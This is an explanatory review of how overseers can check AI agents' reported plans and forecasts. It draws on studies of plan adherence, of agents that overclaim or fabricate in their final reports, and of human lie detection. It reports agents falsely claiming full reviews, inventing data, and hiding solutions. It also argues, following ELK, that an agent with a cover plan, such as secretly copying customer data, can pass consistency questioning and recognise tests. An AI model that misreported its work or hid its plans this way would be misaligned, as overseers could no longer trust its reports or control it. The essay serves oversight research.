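Suppose the firm's agent reports that the database move will take 12 days, and the new system is ready on day 12. The agent may have estimated the job well, or it may have finished on day 8 and waited. An agent can be better at following a schedule than at forecasting one. Astra typically missed a requested time by a factor of 1.2, but its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9. To tell whether the estimate was right, the overseer needs an execution record that shows what the agent was doing each day.

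### Why ratios can tell more than totals

Suppose the agent thinks every step in the database plan will take three times as long as it will. Its baseline report gives 36 days and $42,000, but the job will actually take 12 days and cost $14,000. The firm then decides that half of the customer records don't need cleaning, which cuts the actual time for step A from 3 days to 1.5.

| | Real time | Reported time | Real cost | Reported cost |
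|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 days | 36 days | $14,000 | $42,000 |
| Half the records | 10.5 days | 31.5 days | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| Reduction | 12.5% | 12.5% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

Every reported figure is three times the real one, but each falls by the right proportion. The error cancels when the overseer divides one figure by the other, as it did in the earlier limit on how far a reported cost may fall. It remains when the overseer subtracts them, so the reported saving is 4.5 days, while the real one is 1.5.

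The ratio can mislead if the new instruction contains a fixed number. In reality, the build finishes three days after the staff guide, so a 5-day legal review of the guide delays the whole job by two days. In the inflated plan, the build finishes nine days after the guide, so the review fits into the gap and the job still finishes on day 36. The agent has reasoned correctly from its own estimates, but an overseer who expected a two-day delay, or a proportional one, would wrongly fail the report.

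The overseer should therefore use the figures in the baseline report to work out the expected shift and decide whether a deadline is binding, even if those figures look wrong.

Looking only at totals can also make an agent seem better at planning than it is. In an early experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 forecast roughly an hour and a half for most of the programs it had to rebuild. Its runs happened to average 85 minutes, so its forecasts looked accurate on average. GPT-5.5 tended to give a similar forecast, but its runs averaged only 17.5 minutes. Neither model's forecasts varied much with how long the task actually took. An overseer could discover this only by comparing forecasts for different jobs.

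### Does the error stay constant?

Ratios are reliable only if the agent is wrong by about the same factor before and after the instruction change. None of these five studies tested that, and no other published study appears to have.

The closest evidence comes from the way forecasts grow with the length of the task. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the equation

log(forecast) = α + β × log(real time),

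where α reflects the overall bias. If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to the real time, so the average bias is the same for short and long tasks. If β is 0, the forecast doesn't depend on the real time at all. When the real time doubles, the fitted forecast rises by a factor of 2 to the power β.

| Agent | β | Change in the forecast when the real time doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 1.85 times |
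| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.89 | 1.85 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.12 | 2.17 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 1.18 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 1.14 times |

The first three results are encouraging because those agents' forecasts grow almost in proportion to the real times. The last two come from the early experiment, which covered only program-rebuilding tasks, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

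But these figures compare different tasks, while an overseer compares two versions of one task. They are also averages, so correcting for them would still leave errors in individual forecasts. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing all of Sol's forecasts by three would correct its average bias, but the forecasts would still typically be off by a factor of about 2.6. Some of this remaining error may be the same in two reports on the same job and so cancel out when the overseer compares them, but nobody has measured how much.

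The error may also change when the instructions do. Garikaparthi ran GPT-5 on the same 68 tasks at several levels of reasoning effort. The model's estimates were typically 8.9 times too long at low effort and 3.8 times too long at high effort, apparently because it worked for longer without raising its estimates enough to match. An instruction that makes a job harder, and so makes the agent think more, could have a similar effect. One of the small models estimated 1.8 times the real time for easy tasks but only 0.39 times the real time for very hard ones.

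Lin and colleagues found that agents' judgements about whether they could finish within budget changed during a run and did not always improve. A difference between a report made before the start and one made halfway through could therefore come from the timing as well as the new instruction, so the overseer should ask for both reports at the same stage.

Even a small change in the error can hide a real shift. Suppose the agent's estimates are 3 times too high in the baseline report but 3.4 times too high when it has only half the records to clean. Its second report would give 35.7 days, and almost all of the 12.5% reduction would disappear. The error would have changed by 13%, which is not much more than the effect of replacing "complete" with "finish".

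Reported costs and timelines are safer to compare when the change in instructions is large. An overseer could ask about moving one database and then about moving four similar ones. Even an agent that estimates roughly should report much more work for the four. This is consistent with Garikaparthi's finding that models could usually tell which of two tasks was longer when one took several times as long. When the change is small, the overseer should give more weight to which steps moved and whether the dates still fit together, because those checks don't require accurate estimates.

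An overseer who wants to rely on ratios can measure how stable the error is. The firm could give the agent a set of small database moves, some with a particular constraint and some without it, and have it forecast the cost of each move and then carry it out, several times per move. If the forecasts average 2.5 times the real cost without the constraint and 2.6 times with it, the error is fairly stable for that kind of change. If the figures are 2.5 and 1.6, the ratio between two reports is a poor measure of how much the constraint changes the real cost.

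The overseer should apply any correction to the estimates instead of asking the agent to do it. When Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far off one of its estimates was, its later estimates for individual tasks were still wrong by factors of two to four. The overseer also has to work out the correction for the specific agent in use, since the size of the bias varied widely between models in all of these tests.

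## Do agents carry out the plans they report?

Agents often carry out only part of the plan they report. Some departures are sensible, since an agent that finds a better approach should take it. Other apparent departures are measurement errors, because it is hard to match a written step to an action. An overseer needs the execution record to find out whether an agent kept to its plan, because agents' final accounts often describe unfinished work as complete.

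### Keeping to a declared plan

Oota and colleagues had three openly available models choose one of four kinds of plan for each task and then write the plan out:

- a fixed plan, which the agent will not revise
- a step-by-step plan, which the agent may revise after each result
- a tree of goals and subgoals
- several rival plans, from which the agent picks the best.

The researchers then put the plan in the prompt of an ordinary agent that chose one action at a time. Nothing forced the agent to follow the plan. A program later compared the plan with the log of actions and passed a run only if every step appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take other actions in between.

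| Share of runs that kept the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Website tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Website tasks (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Oota and colleagues summarise the first three rows as 22–45%, but Gemma's 12.1% is outside that range. For WebArena, their text gives higher rates (65.6–69.1%) and shorter plans than their table does, so the last row is less certain than the others.

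Agents carried out short plans more often than long ones. In the household tasks, the three models carried out 36.5–49.6% of plans with four or five steps, 4.8–21.4% of plans with six or seven, and at most 1.2% of plans with eight to ten. Some of this decline is expected because longer plans have more steps that can fail. An agent with an 85% chance of carrying out each step, independently of the others, would complete 52% of its four-step plans but only 20% of its ten-step plans. For two of the three models, the rate fell faster than this compounding would predict. Possible reasons are that longer plans go with harder tasks and that each run was limited to 24 actions.

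A run could fail even if the agent hadn't broken a commitment. DeepSeek chose step-by-step plans for at least 107 of the 134 household tasks in every round of testing. These plans let the agent change later steps, but the program still checked for the steps the agent had first written down.

People also found these runs hard to judge. Two annotators independently checked 100 household runs and agreed on 71. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.35. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.31 and 0.34.

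### When software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues also built software that makes an agent work through its plan in the form it chose. For a tree of goals, for example, the software hands out the subgoals one by one. These are DeepSeek's success rates:

| | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Agent's chosen kind, enforced | Best single kind, enforced on every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 44.0% | 48.0% | 72.1% | 91.8% |
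| Software problems | 38.4% | 36.0% | 41.5% | 44.2% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 46.0% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.1% | 5.7% |

Putting the plan in the prompt made little difference. The headline rise in household-task success, from 48.0% to 91.8%, came from using rival plans on every task, whatever the agent had chosen. The software tried up to four of these plans, and a judge picked the best attempt. The extra attempts explain only part of the gain, because three ordinary attempts with the same judge succeeded 52.6% of the time. When the software enforced the agent's own choice of plan, success rose to 72.1% in the household tasks and hardly changed on WebArena.

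Even with enforcement, agents left much of their plans undone. On the software problems, DeepSeek's tree plans averaged nearly 14 steps, and it completed about two. It finished the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks, yet its best success rate, 44.2%, came with this kind of plan. It evidently fixed many problems without doing most of what it had reported. An overseer who approves a price for each of 14 steps may therefore be approving steps that the agent will never carry out.

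### How measurement can create a mismatch

Other research suggests that agents nearly always do what they have just decided to do. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker against one another. Each model wrote out its reasoning, then gave its move in a fixed format that the game software could read.

Wang first used a simple program to find each model's decision by searching its reasoning for phrases such as "should raise". By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5 made a different move from the one it had decided on 26.4% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 22.0% of the time. But the program often picked out a move that the model had only mentioned while considering its options. When Wang had the models state their decision on a separate, labelled line, the mismatch rate fell to 0.7% for Haiku and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. For a third model,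 DeepSeek-Reasoner, it was 1.4%, although only 62% of its responses included the line.

The problem is worse for long plans, because the program has to match every step. If it misses 5% of the steps that an agent carries out, it will fail 40% of ten-step plans that the agent followed perfectly. Nobody knows how much of the gap in the declared-plan study arose this way, but the annotators' disagreements suggest that some of it did.

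Still, a poker decision is much easier to stick to than a plan. The model states its decision and makes its move in the same response, so it receives no new information in between and has no time to lose track. An agent moving a database might take hundreds of actions, many after seeing something unexpected. Even if it departed from its plan at only 1.4% of its actions, it would depart at least once in 59 actions more than half the time.

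Wang found a bigger gap between the models' reasoning and their decisions. In one poker hand, Haiku estimated that it had a 42% chance of winning and needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It had just restated a rule to raise if the first figure exceeded the second by more than five points, but it called because the hand seemed marginal. Of 218 such errors, 99.5% were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

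An agent's plan report may contain similar rules, such as "I will stop if the cost passes $14,000." The poker results suggest that an overseer should trust the agent less to apply such a rule correctly than to carry out a decision it has already stated. Having separate software stop the spending at $14,000 would be safer.

The overseer can also make the plan easier to check by asking for numbered steps that each state one action, the file or system it affects, and a result that will appear in the log. "Export the customer table to the staging server" is much easier to find in an execution record than "prepare the data". A person should check a sample of the program's matching decisions, including some that it marked as failures.

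### What agents report afterwards

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests how far overseers can trust an agent's closing summary without reading the log. In its test, OverclaimBench, agents review a set of files, for example to decide whether a payments service is ready for release. All the files together fit within the amount of text the model can take in at once. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line that appeared only in that file.

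The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, they misled the user by claiming a full review or by not disclosing the unread files.

| | Runs with every file read | Incomplete runs: false claim of a full review | Incomplete runs: gap not disclosed | Incomplete runs: gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
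| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 53% | 27% | 20% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files: 58.2%, against 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to delegate work to other agents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent misled the user in 83–100% of runs, depending on the model.

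These rates come from tasks that the researchers designed to be demanding, because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

Data from ordinary use give lower figures. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), the AI research group Transluce had a language model judge about 8,600 real coding sessions. Transluce found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and in 0.1% of its own sessions. "Severe" meant flagrant or having serious consequences, such as untested code going live. Including overselling of any severity raised the figures to 34.7% and 5.7%.

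The broader count is closer to OverclaimBench's, where agents misled the user in 55% of all runs. Both of Transluce's figures may miss some cases, because a judge has to check the whole session to notice what a summary leaves out.

In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a design and record the answers. Its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 blank replies. The agent treated each blank as a choice and saved a list of decisions that the user had never made. The user discovered this only when they asked where the answers had come from.

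*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of inaccurate claims overstated success, and 13.3% misreported actions, quantities or check results. For example, one agent added four to-do files to the existing six, then reported that there were now 14 instead of 10.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its own models, including several fabrications. 李佳's Chinese news article about the reports, *当AI开始"撒谎"，OpenAI披露旗舰模型六起"异常行为"*, describes a model that couldn't find the data it needed, invented plausible historical values, and hid this until someone asked about it directly. Another model finished a coding task, uploaded the answer to the internet, and then pretended to have found it with a browser. According to OpenAI, such behaviour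 usually appeared during training, so these cases show what models can do, not how often users will encounter it.

### When the final report resembles the abandoned plan

A final report can also leave out a change of plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared what coding agents planned, did and reported in the 5,851 sessions of the SWE-chat collection. They sorted all three into six types of action, such as reading files, editing them and running commands. On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps, and their final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions.

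To see which record the final report resembled more, the researchers calculated

similarity to the plan − similarity to the log.

Each similarity is the share of the report's sequence of actions that also appears, in the same order, in the record it is compared with. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did. The median across all sessions was zero, so reports weren't generally closer to the plan. But the score tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the largest departures, the reports typically resembled the plan more than what the agent did.

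Some of this trend follows from the definitions. The score can be positive only if the agent departed from the plan, because when the log contains every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect, so the correlation probably overstates how far the reports themselves drifted.

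Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also caution that only 2,327 sessions had all three records, and that half of the reports contained four claims or fewer, which makes the score coarse. They used a language model to judge whether each claim was true, but drew no conclusions from its judgements because they agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.185) and tended to favour the agent. They add that their results do not show that the agents meant to mislead anyone, or that the reports were wrong about the outcome.

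In the database job, the danger is that the agent skips the staff guide and then sends a summary based on its original four steps. An overseer who compared the plan report with this summary would find that they matched.

### Three explanations for a departure

An agent may skip a step in its reported plan because it learned something that justified the change, lost track of the plan, or never had the plan.

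| Explanation | Example from the database job | What the execution record would probably show | Could an instruction change reveal it before the work starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reason | The firm already has a staff guide, so the agent doesn't write one | The agent finds the old guide, then changes course | Partly, if the overseer can foresee the situation |
| Lost track | The agent spends days fixing import errors and forgets the guide | The step disappears without any new information about it | Probably not |
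| Never held the plan | The agent listed a guide because such plans usually include one | Little connection between the plan and the work from the start | Often, if the agent made up the report |

One run in the declared-plan study seems to combine the first two. The agent had to heat a tomato and throw it away, and its plan allowed for the tomato being in the fridge or on the countertop. It opened the fridge, then sensibly took the tomato from the countertop. After that it kept opening, closing and examining the microwave, and the published list of actions ends before the agent reaches the garbage can.

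Nobody has measured how common each explanation is, but there are some clues. In the SWE-chat sessions, developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code later if the agent had departed further from its plan, which suggests that many departures did no harm. Oota and colleagues' results for fixed plans, which the software did not let the agent revise, point both ways. DeepSeek solved 55.6% of the household tasks with an enforced fixed plan and 48.0% with a plan it was free to ignore. On WebArena the order was reversed, at 37.2% and 47.2%. Freedom to depart from the plan seems to have helped on those websites but not in the simulated household. (The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differed in other ways too.)

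An overseer can prepare for sensible departures from a plan by asking about likely obstacles in advance. For example, the overseer might add the instruction "Assume that the import tool can't read records from before 2015." If the agent reports that it would convert those records first, and later does so when the tool fails, the overseer has a good explanation for the extra step. This works only for obstacles that the overseer thinks of, and agents don't always do what they said they would do in a hypothetical case.

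Changing the instructions is much less useful for predicting whether an agent will lose track of its plan. The agent writes each new plan report with the instructions in front of it, so it may pass every check and still forget to write the guide a week later. Shorter plans, reminders and software that enforces the steps are more promising. Reminders can also help explain a skipped step. If the agent regularly skips the guide in trial runs but writes it when the software repeats the plan halfway through, it had probably forgotten. But reminders won't necessarily make the agent succeed at the job, since repeating the constraints did little for most models' success rates in Liu and colleagues' tests.

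The check is best suited to detecting fabricated reports. An agent that fails it may still follow the plan it reported, because once the report is in the conversation, the agent can read it and act on it, even if the report was fabricated. An agent that reports a cover plan to hide its real one may well pass, so finding the hidden plan may require other evidence, such as the execution record or detectors applied to the model's internal activity.

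The overseer can make departures from the plan easier to interpret by telling the agent to note each one as it happens and say what prompted it. If the agent writes that it skipped the guide because the firm already had one, the execution record should show that it opened the old guide before deciding.

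## Does asking people unexpected questions about their plans expose false ones?

Psychologists have tried a similar check on people by asking them unexpected questions about their plans. The questions separated liars from truth-tellers in some experiments, but several later ones found no effect, and interviewers who asked such questions did no better than chance overall. An overseer can use parts of the method, but the main reasons it might work on people apply only weakly to AI agents.

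### Why surprise might help

A border officer, like an AI's overseer, often has to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. People are bad at this kind of judgement. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, cite a review of 206 studies in which people told truth from lies correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

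Liars usually prepare, so a traveller with a false story will have an answer ready for "What is the purpose of your trip?" but perhaps not for "Which part was hardest to plan?" An honest traveller can remember making the arrangements, while a liar has to invent an answer on the spot.

Lying may also take more mental effort (*cognitive load*) than telling the truth. *Outsmarting the Liars*, a review of such methods by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, lists several reasons. Liars have to invent a plausible story, remember what they have said, control their manner, watch the interviewer's reactions and hold back the truth. If this takes up much of their attention, an extra demand should be harder for them than for truth-tellers.

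### Experiments that found a difference

The best-known result concerns a past event. In an earlier paper also called *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) questioned the members of each pair separately about having lunch together in a restaurant. Some pairs had eaten there, and the others pretended they had. All had time to prepare.

When the interviewer asked the pairs what they had done in the restaurant, the researchers couldn't tell the lying pairs from the honest ones by how well their answers matched. The interviewer then asked questions like who had finished eating first and had each person sketch the room. The liars' answers now matched less well, and the researchers could classify up to 80% of pairs correctly. The sketches were especially useful because a liar can mention a table without saying where it stood, but has to put it somewhere in a drawing.

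In *The effect of question expectedness and experience on lying about intentions*, Warmelink, Vrij and colleagues (2012) interviewed 43 people who were about to take a trip and 43 who pretended to be. They matched the liars' destinations and reasons for travelling to those of the truth-tellers. Everyone had at least three days to prepare. In a separate pilot study, 44 people listed the questions they would expect in such an interview.

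| Questions about | How many of the 44 expected a typical question | Who gave more detail |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts, such as the purpose | 17.5 | Liars |
| Travel to the destination | 4.5 | Truth-tellers |
| The main event of the trip | 0.3 | No clear difference |
| How they planned it | About 0 | No clear difference |

The planning questions were the least expected, but they distinguished liars from truth-tellers only among people who had made the same trip before. No category of question distinguished them among people who hadn't, so surprise alone can't explain the results.

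Warmelink and colleagues got a clearer result by comparing each person's answers with one another. They divided the average number of details a person gave in the three less expected categories by the number they gave about basic facts. This ratio averaged 8.9 for truth-tellers and 5.1 for liars. The best cut-off correctly classified 69% of the people it placed in one group and 75% of those it placed in the other. The researchers chose that cut-off using the same 86 people, so it would probably be less accurate with new people.

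*True and false intentions* (Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues, 2013) provides the strongest evidence for planning questions. Half of the 70 students in the study planned to buy two gifts in a shopping mall. The other half planned to leave a memory stick of "illegal" material in a shop at the mall, and prepared a cover story about shopping. The researchers stopped the students before they set off and asked five questions about what they intended to do, then six about how they had planned it.

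Liars and truth-tellers gave answers of similar length when asked to describe their intentions (113 and 99 words on average). When asked to describe their planning, truth-tellers used 116 words and liars only 65. Independent raters also found the truth-tellers' accounts of their planning more detailed.

But the liars did not rate the planning questions as harder than the truth-tellers did, although the theory of mental load predicts that they would. Sooniste and colleagues suggest that the liars made the task easier for themselves by saying less.

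In Sooniste's thesis, *Discriminating Between True and False Intentions* (2015), pairs and groups of four planned either an innocent errand or a mock crime. Liars agreed with one another less than truth-tellers did, but only on the unexpected questions about planning.

### Experiments that did not

In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019) had students plan to install either a presentation program or a virus on a university computer. The students with the virus prepared a cover story about making a presentation. A researcher posing as an IT employee stopped each student at the computer and asked five questions about their intentions and five about their planning.

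The planning questions surprised people, and both groups found them harder. But in the 75 usable interviews, liars averaged 7.1 details on these questions, against 5.2 for truth-tellers, a difference that could be chance. The liars had ten minutes to plan and the same information about the program as the truth-tellers, so some may have worked out their cover story properly.

Bogaard and colleagues also tabulated 13 earlier experiments on true and false intentions, 12 of which had measured detail:

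- Six found no difference.
- Two found that liars gave less detail.
- Two found that liars gave more.
- In the other two, by Warmelink and Sooniste and their colleagues, the result depended on the question.

Another attempt, *Unexpected questions in deception detection interviews*, used questions modelled on Warmelink's in two studies of 85 and 84 students. In the first, students described their own plans for later that day. In the second, the researchers gave students an errand. Neither study found that unexpected questions widened the gap between liars and truth-tellers. In the second, both groups gave about 20 details when answering the planning questions. Asking the unexpected questions first made no difference to lie detection either.

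It isn't clear why the earlier effect disappeared. All of these studies were small, and Bogaard and colleagues point out that the published literature may exaggerate how much liars and truth-tellers differ. False plans may also be harder to detect than lies about past events, because a truthful person has no memories of a trip they haven't taken, so their account contains less detail for a liar to match.

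### Whether interviewers can use the answers

Even when answers differ on average, an interviewer may not notice. Parkhouse and Ormerod had 60 people move boxes between two buildings and another 60 pretend to have done so. Ten trained interviewers asked each person five general questions, then five more that were either general, about planning, or about places and times. A separate group of 111 people later read transcripts of the last five answers. These are the shares of correct judgements:

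| Last five questions | Interviewers | Transcript readers |
|---|---|---|
| General | 48% | 52% |
| Planning | 50% | 58% |
| Places and times | 65% | 68% |

None of the interviewers' scores was clearly better than chance, though each is based on only 40 interviews. Interviewers tended to believe people, so they were right about 70% of the truth-tellers but only 38% of the liars. The readers did better than chance on both kinds of unexpected question, perhaps because they had no body language to distract them.

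One planning question was what the person would have done if they couldn't get in by the main door. This resembles the "what if" question an overseer might ask an agent, but it came from the least successful set of unexpected questions. Both groups had been told in advance to think about that problem, so liars may have had an answer ready. Parkhouse and Ormerod also suggest that questions about reasoning can help liars by giving them a framework for a plausible answer.

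Reviews of the wider approach, which includes other ways of adding mental load, reach different conclusions about how well it works. Parkhouse and Ormerod describe a 2017 meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues that put its accuracy at 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Critics objected that the 71% figure mixed people's judgements with statistical sorting of transcripts. When they separated the two, people were right 62% of the time and the statistical methods 78%.

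*Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) puts people's lie-detection accuracy at 60%, or 55% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Observers scored 76% if they had been told what to look for and 52% if they didn't know. Mac Giolla and Luke caution that the studies varied a lot and rarely tested liars who were trying to beat the method.

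### When a constraint burdens honest people too

An interviewer can also make a familiar question harder by adding a constraint, such as asking for the story in reverse order. Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2007), in *Increasing Cognitive Load to Facilitate Lie Detection*, tried this with 80 students. Half had played a board game, and the other half had taken £10 from a wallet and pretended to have been playing. Police officers who watched some of the recorded interviews recognised 42% of the lies told in the normal order and 60% of those told in reverse.

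Describing something in reverse order is hard for everyone. Vrij and colleagues acknowledge that a truthful person who struggles to remember an event may have to think harder than someone inventing one. Parkhouse and Ormerod asked a set of questions about places and times that included a request to describe the task backwards, and people found that set the hardest. Liars found the interviews harder overall, but unexpected questions added about as much difficulty for truth-tellers as for liars. An interviewer who treats hesitation or a lack of detail as a sign of lying will therefore accuse some honest people.

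*A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* reports preliminary evidence that asking people to describe their plans in reverse order doesn't help expose false ones. In *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection*, Neequaye argues more broadly that researchers haven't specified the assumptions of cognitive load theory well enough to know whether they are true.

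Changing an agent's instructions has the same drawback to a greater degree, because a new deadline changes the task itself, whereas telling a story backwards leaves the events unchanged. An honest agent then has to plan again, as an honest traveller does when a flight is cancelled. The earlier tests on household tasks and block puzzles showed the same burden on models that were not concealing anything.

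### What carries over to AI

None of these experiments had AI respondents, so the comparison depends on why the method might work.

A human liar gets into trouble when the prepared answers run out, but lack of preparation matters much less for an AI, which can work out a new answer on the spot. If the firm asks its agent who will test the staff guide, the agent can give a sensible reply within seconds even if it had never considered testing. The overseer learns more by checking whether that reply fits the steps and dates already in the plan.

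An honest agent may also have no memory of making its plan, which is a truth-teller's main advantage. In a fresh session, an agent that planned carefully and one that fabricated its report would both have to make up an answer to "Which part was hardest to plan?" Questions about consequences, such as what happens if a build is late, avoid this problem because an honest agent can derive the answer from its plan.

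Mental load is harder to judge. An agent that communicates in text has no facial expression to control, and within a conversation it can reread its story instead of remembering it. It might still make mistakes in keeping two plans consistent, but questioning may not expose a cover plan it has fully worked out.

Response speed is also a doubtful clue. *False Identity Detection Using Complex Sentences* describes computer tests in which people using a false identity were slower and made more errors on unexpected questions. But an agent that takes longer to answer may be working on a harder question. The amount of detail means little too, since a model can write 65 or 116 words about a plan whether or not it did any planning.

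*Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* identifies rehearsal as a likely way for liars to beat these methods. The equivalent for an AI would be training on many similar checks, which could teach it to give consistent answers without making its reports more honest.

Some of the method does transfer. Warmelink's ratio compares a person with themselves, much as an overseer compares an agent's new report with its baseline. Observers who knew what to look for did better, which is another reason to write down the expected shift beforehand. A rough equivalent of the restaurant sketch is to ask for the plan as a day-by-day calendar, because a calendar shows which jobs overlap and a list of steps may not.

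The lunch experiment is the hardest to replicate with AI models. Two people who separately make up details of a meal will probably disagree about who finished first. But because two copies of one model have learned the same habits, they may agree without having conferred. If both fabricate a plan for the database move, both may allow three days for cleaning the data because that sounds typical.

The overseer learns more from agreement when the answer depends on a fact the agent could find only by looking. If the agent has access to the customer records, for example, the overseer could ask two separate sessions which part of the database contains the most duplicates and how that affects the cleaning. Two sessions that guess may well give the same answer, but the overseer can check whether it is right.

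## Can an AI with a hidden plan give consistent answers?

An AI can answer consistently about a plan it doesn't mean to follow if it is capable enough to plan how to do the job honestly. It reports that honest plan and follows a different one. The overseer then can't learn which plan the AI will follow by asking more questions about the reported one. Real agents don't always meet these conditions, so the check has some value against deception. Training an agent to pass the check could remove that value.

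### The argument from cover plans

Suppose the firm's agent intends to move the database and also to keep a copy of the customer list for itself. The argument that questioning can't expose it has three premises:

1. An agent that could do the reported job honestly can work out the honest plan for it under any instruction change.
2. The agent can report that plan while intending to follow another.
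3. It does so every time the overseer asks.

If all three hold, the agent gives any particular set of answers exactly as often as an honest agent of the same ability would. In terms of probability,

P(answers | cover plan) / P(answers | honest plan) = 1.

This fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, the number by which the answers multiply the starting odds. Here it is 1, so if the odds of a cover plan were 1 to 99 at the start, they are still 1 to 99 after fifty questions.

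An agent with a hidden plan doesn't have to give perfectly consistent answers to avoid detection. If honest agents fail 20% of the checks because planning is hard, an agent reporting a cover plan will also fail about 20%, since it is doing the same planning.

An earlier form of this argument appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. In its main example, an AI runs a vault that holds a diamond, and a second program, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening inside. An honest reporter passes on what the AI knows, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the vault's camera would believe. If a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the human simulator will say that the diamond is still there. The two reporters agree on every question whose answer people can check,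 so training on those questions can't favour the honest one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for solutions, and one family of proposals was close to an instruction change. The tester alters one fact in the AI's picture of the world, lets the consequences play out, and asks a person whether the reporter's other answers are still plausible. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A dishonest reporter could detect the alteration, infer which "what if" the tester had in mind, and answer as a person would expect in that case, and so "pass all consistency tests".

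These examples are thought experiments. ARC rejects a method as soon as anyone can describe a case that defeats it, so the examples show that a consistency test can fail, but they don't show that real models defeat such tests.

### How the database agent would answer

The table compares reports from an honest agent with those from an equally able agent that also wants a copy of the customer list.

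| Instruction change | Honest agent | Agent with a cover plan | Effect on the hidden plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Finish by day 20" | Day 12, $14,000 | Day 12, $14,000 | None |
| "Lawyers must review the guide for 5 days" | Day 14, $14,000 | Day 14, $14,000 | None |
| "Skip the data cleaning" | Day 9, $11,000 | Day 9, $11,000 | The agent loses the step during which it meant to make the copy |
| "No data may leave the firm's network" | Day 12, $14,000 | Day 12, $14,000 | The copy would now break a rule |

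The ban on moving data restricts the plan the agent means to follow but not the plan in its report. The agent must either give up the copy or break the ban, but it can report the same plan in both cases. The overseer therefore sees no sign of the hidden plan, even after choosing exactly the right constraint.

### Where the premises can fail

An agent with a hidden plan may fail consistency checks because it isn't able to plan the job it claims to be doing. An honest agent of the same ability would fail them too, so the overseer learns less from a failure than it might seem. A failure is more informative when an honest agent would have turned the job down. For example, a dishonest agent might accept work beyond its ability to get access to something it wants, and then be caught by questions about how it would do that work.

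Planning two things at once also takes effort. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that models of the time needed long written reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, and tended to state any deceptive intent in it. They expect this to become less reliable as models do more reasoning without writing it down. The extra effort depends on the hidden plan. Secretly moving the firm to a different system would need a second schedule, but copying a list adds one step to a plan the agent has to make anyway. Bai and colleagues found that token use on the same problem often doubles from one run to another. The overseer therefore wouldn't notice the extra thought.

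The hidden plan may need resources that the cover plan can't explain. If copying the list takes half a day, the total won't reveal it, because a 12-day estimate can easily be off by that much. But if the agent asks for an account on an outside server, which none of its four steps needs, the request is evidence of a hidden plan, even if the agent's answers about its plan are flawless. The argument covers only questions about the plan, not requests like this one. However, an agent that already has all the access it needs won't have to make the request.

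Finally, the agent may not recognise that it is being tested. An agent that gives the honest plan to everyone who asks doesn't need to recognise anything. Recognition matters when a question touches the hidden plan without appearing to, or when the overseer hands over the changed task as real work and watches what happens. Models can sometimes spot a test. Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of whoever had written the prompts in MASK, a test of honesty. It often named AI safety researchers, which it rarely did for prompts from real users. (Being asked may have made it more suspicious than it would otherwise have been.)

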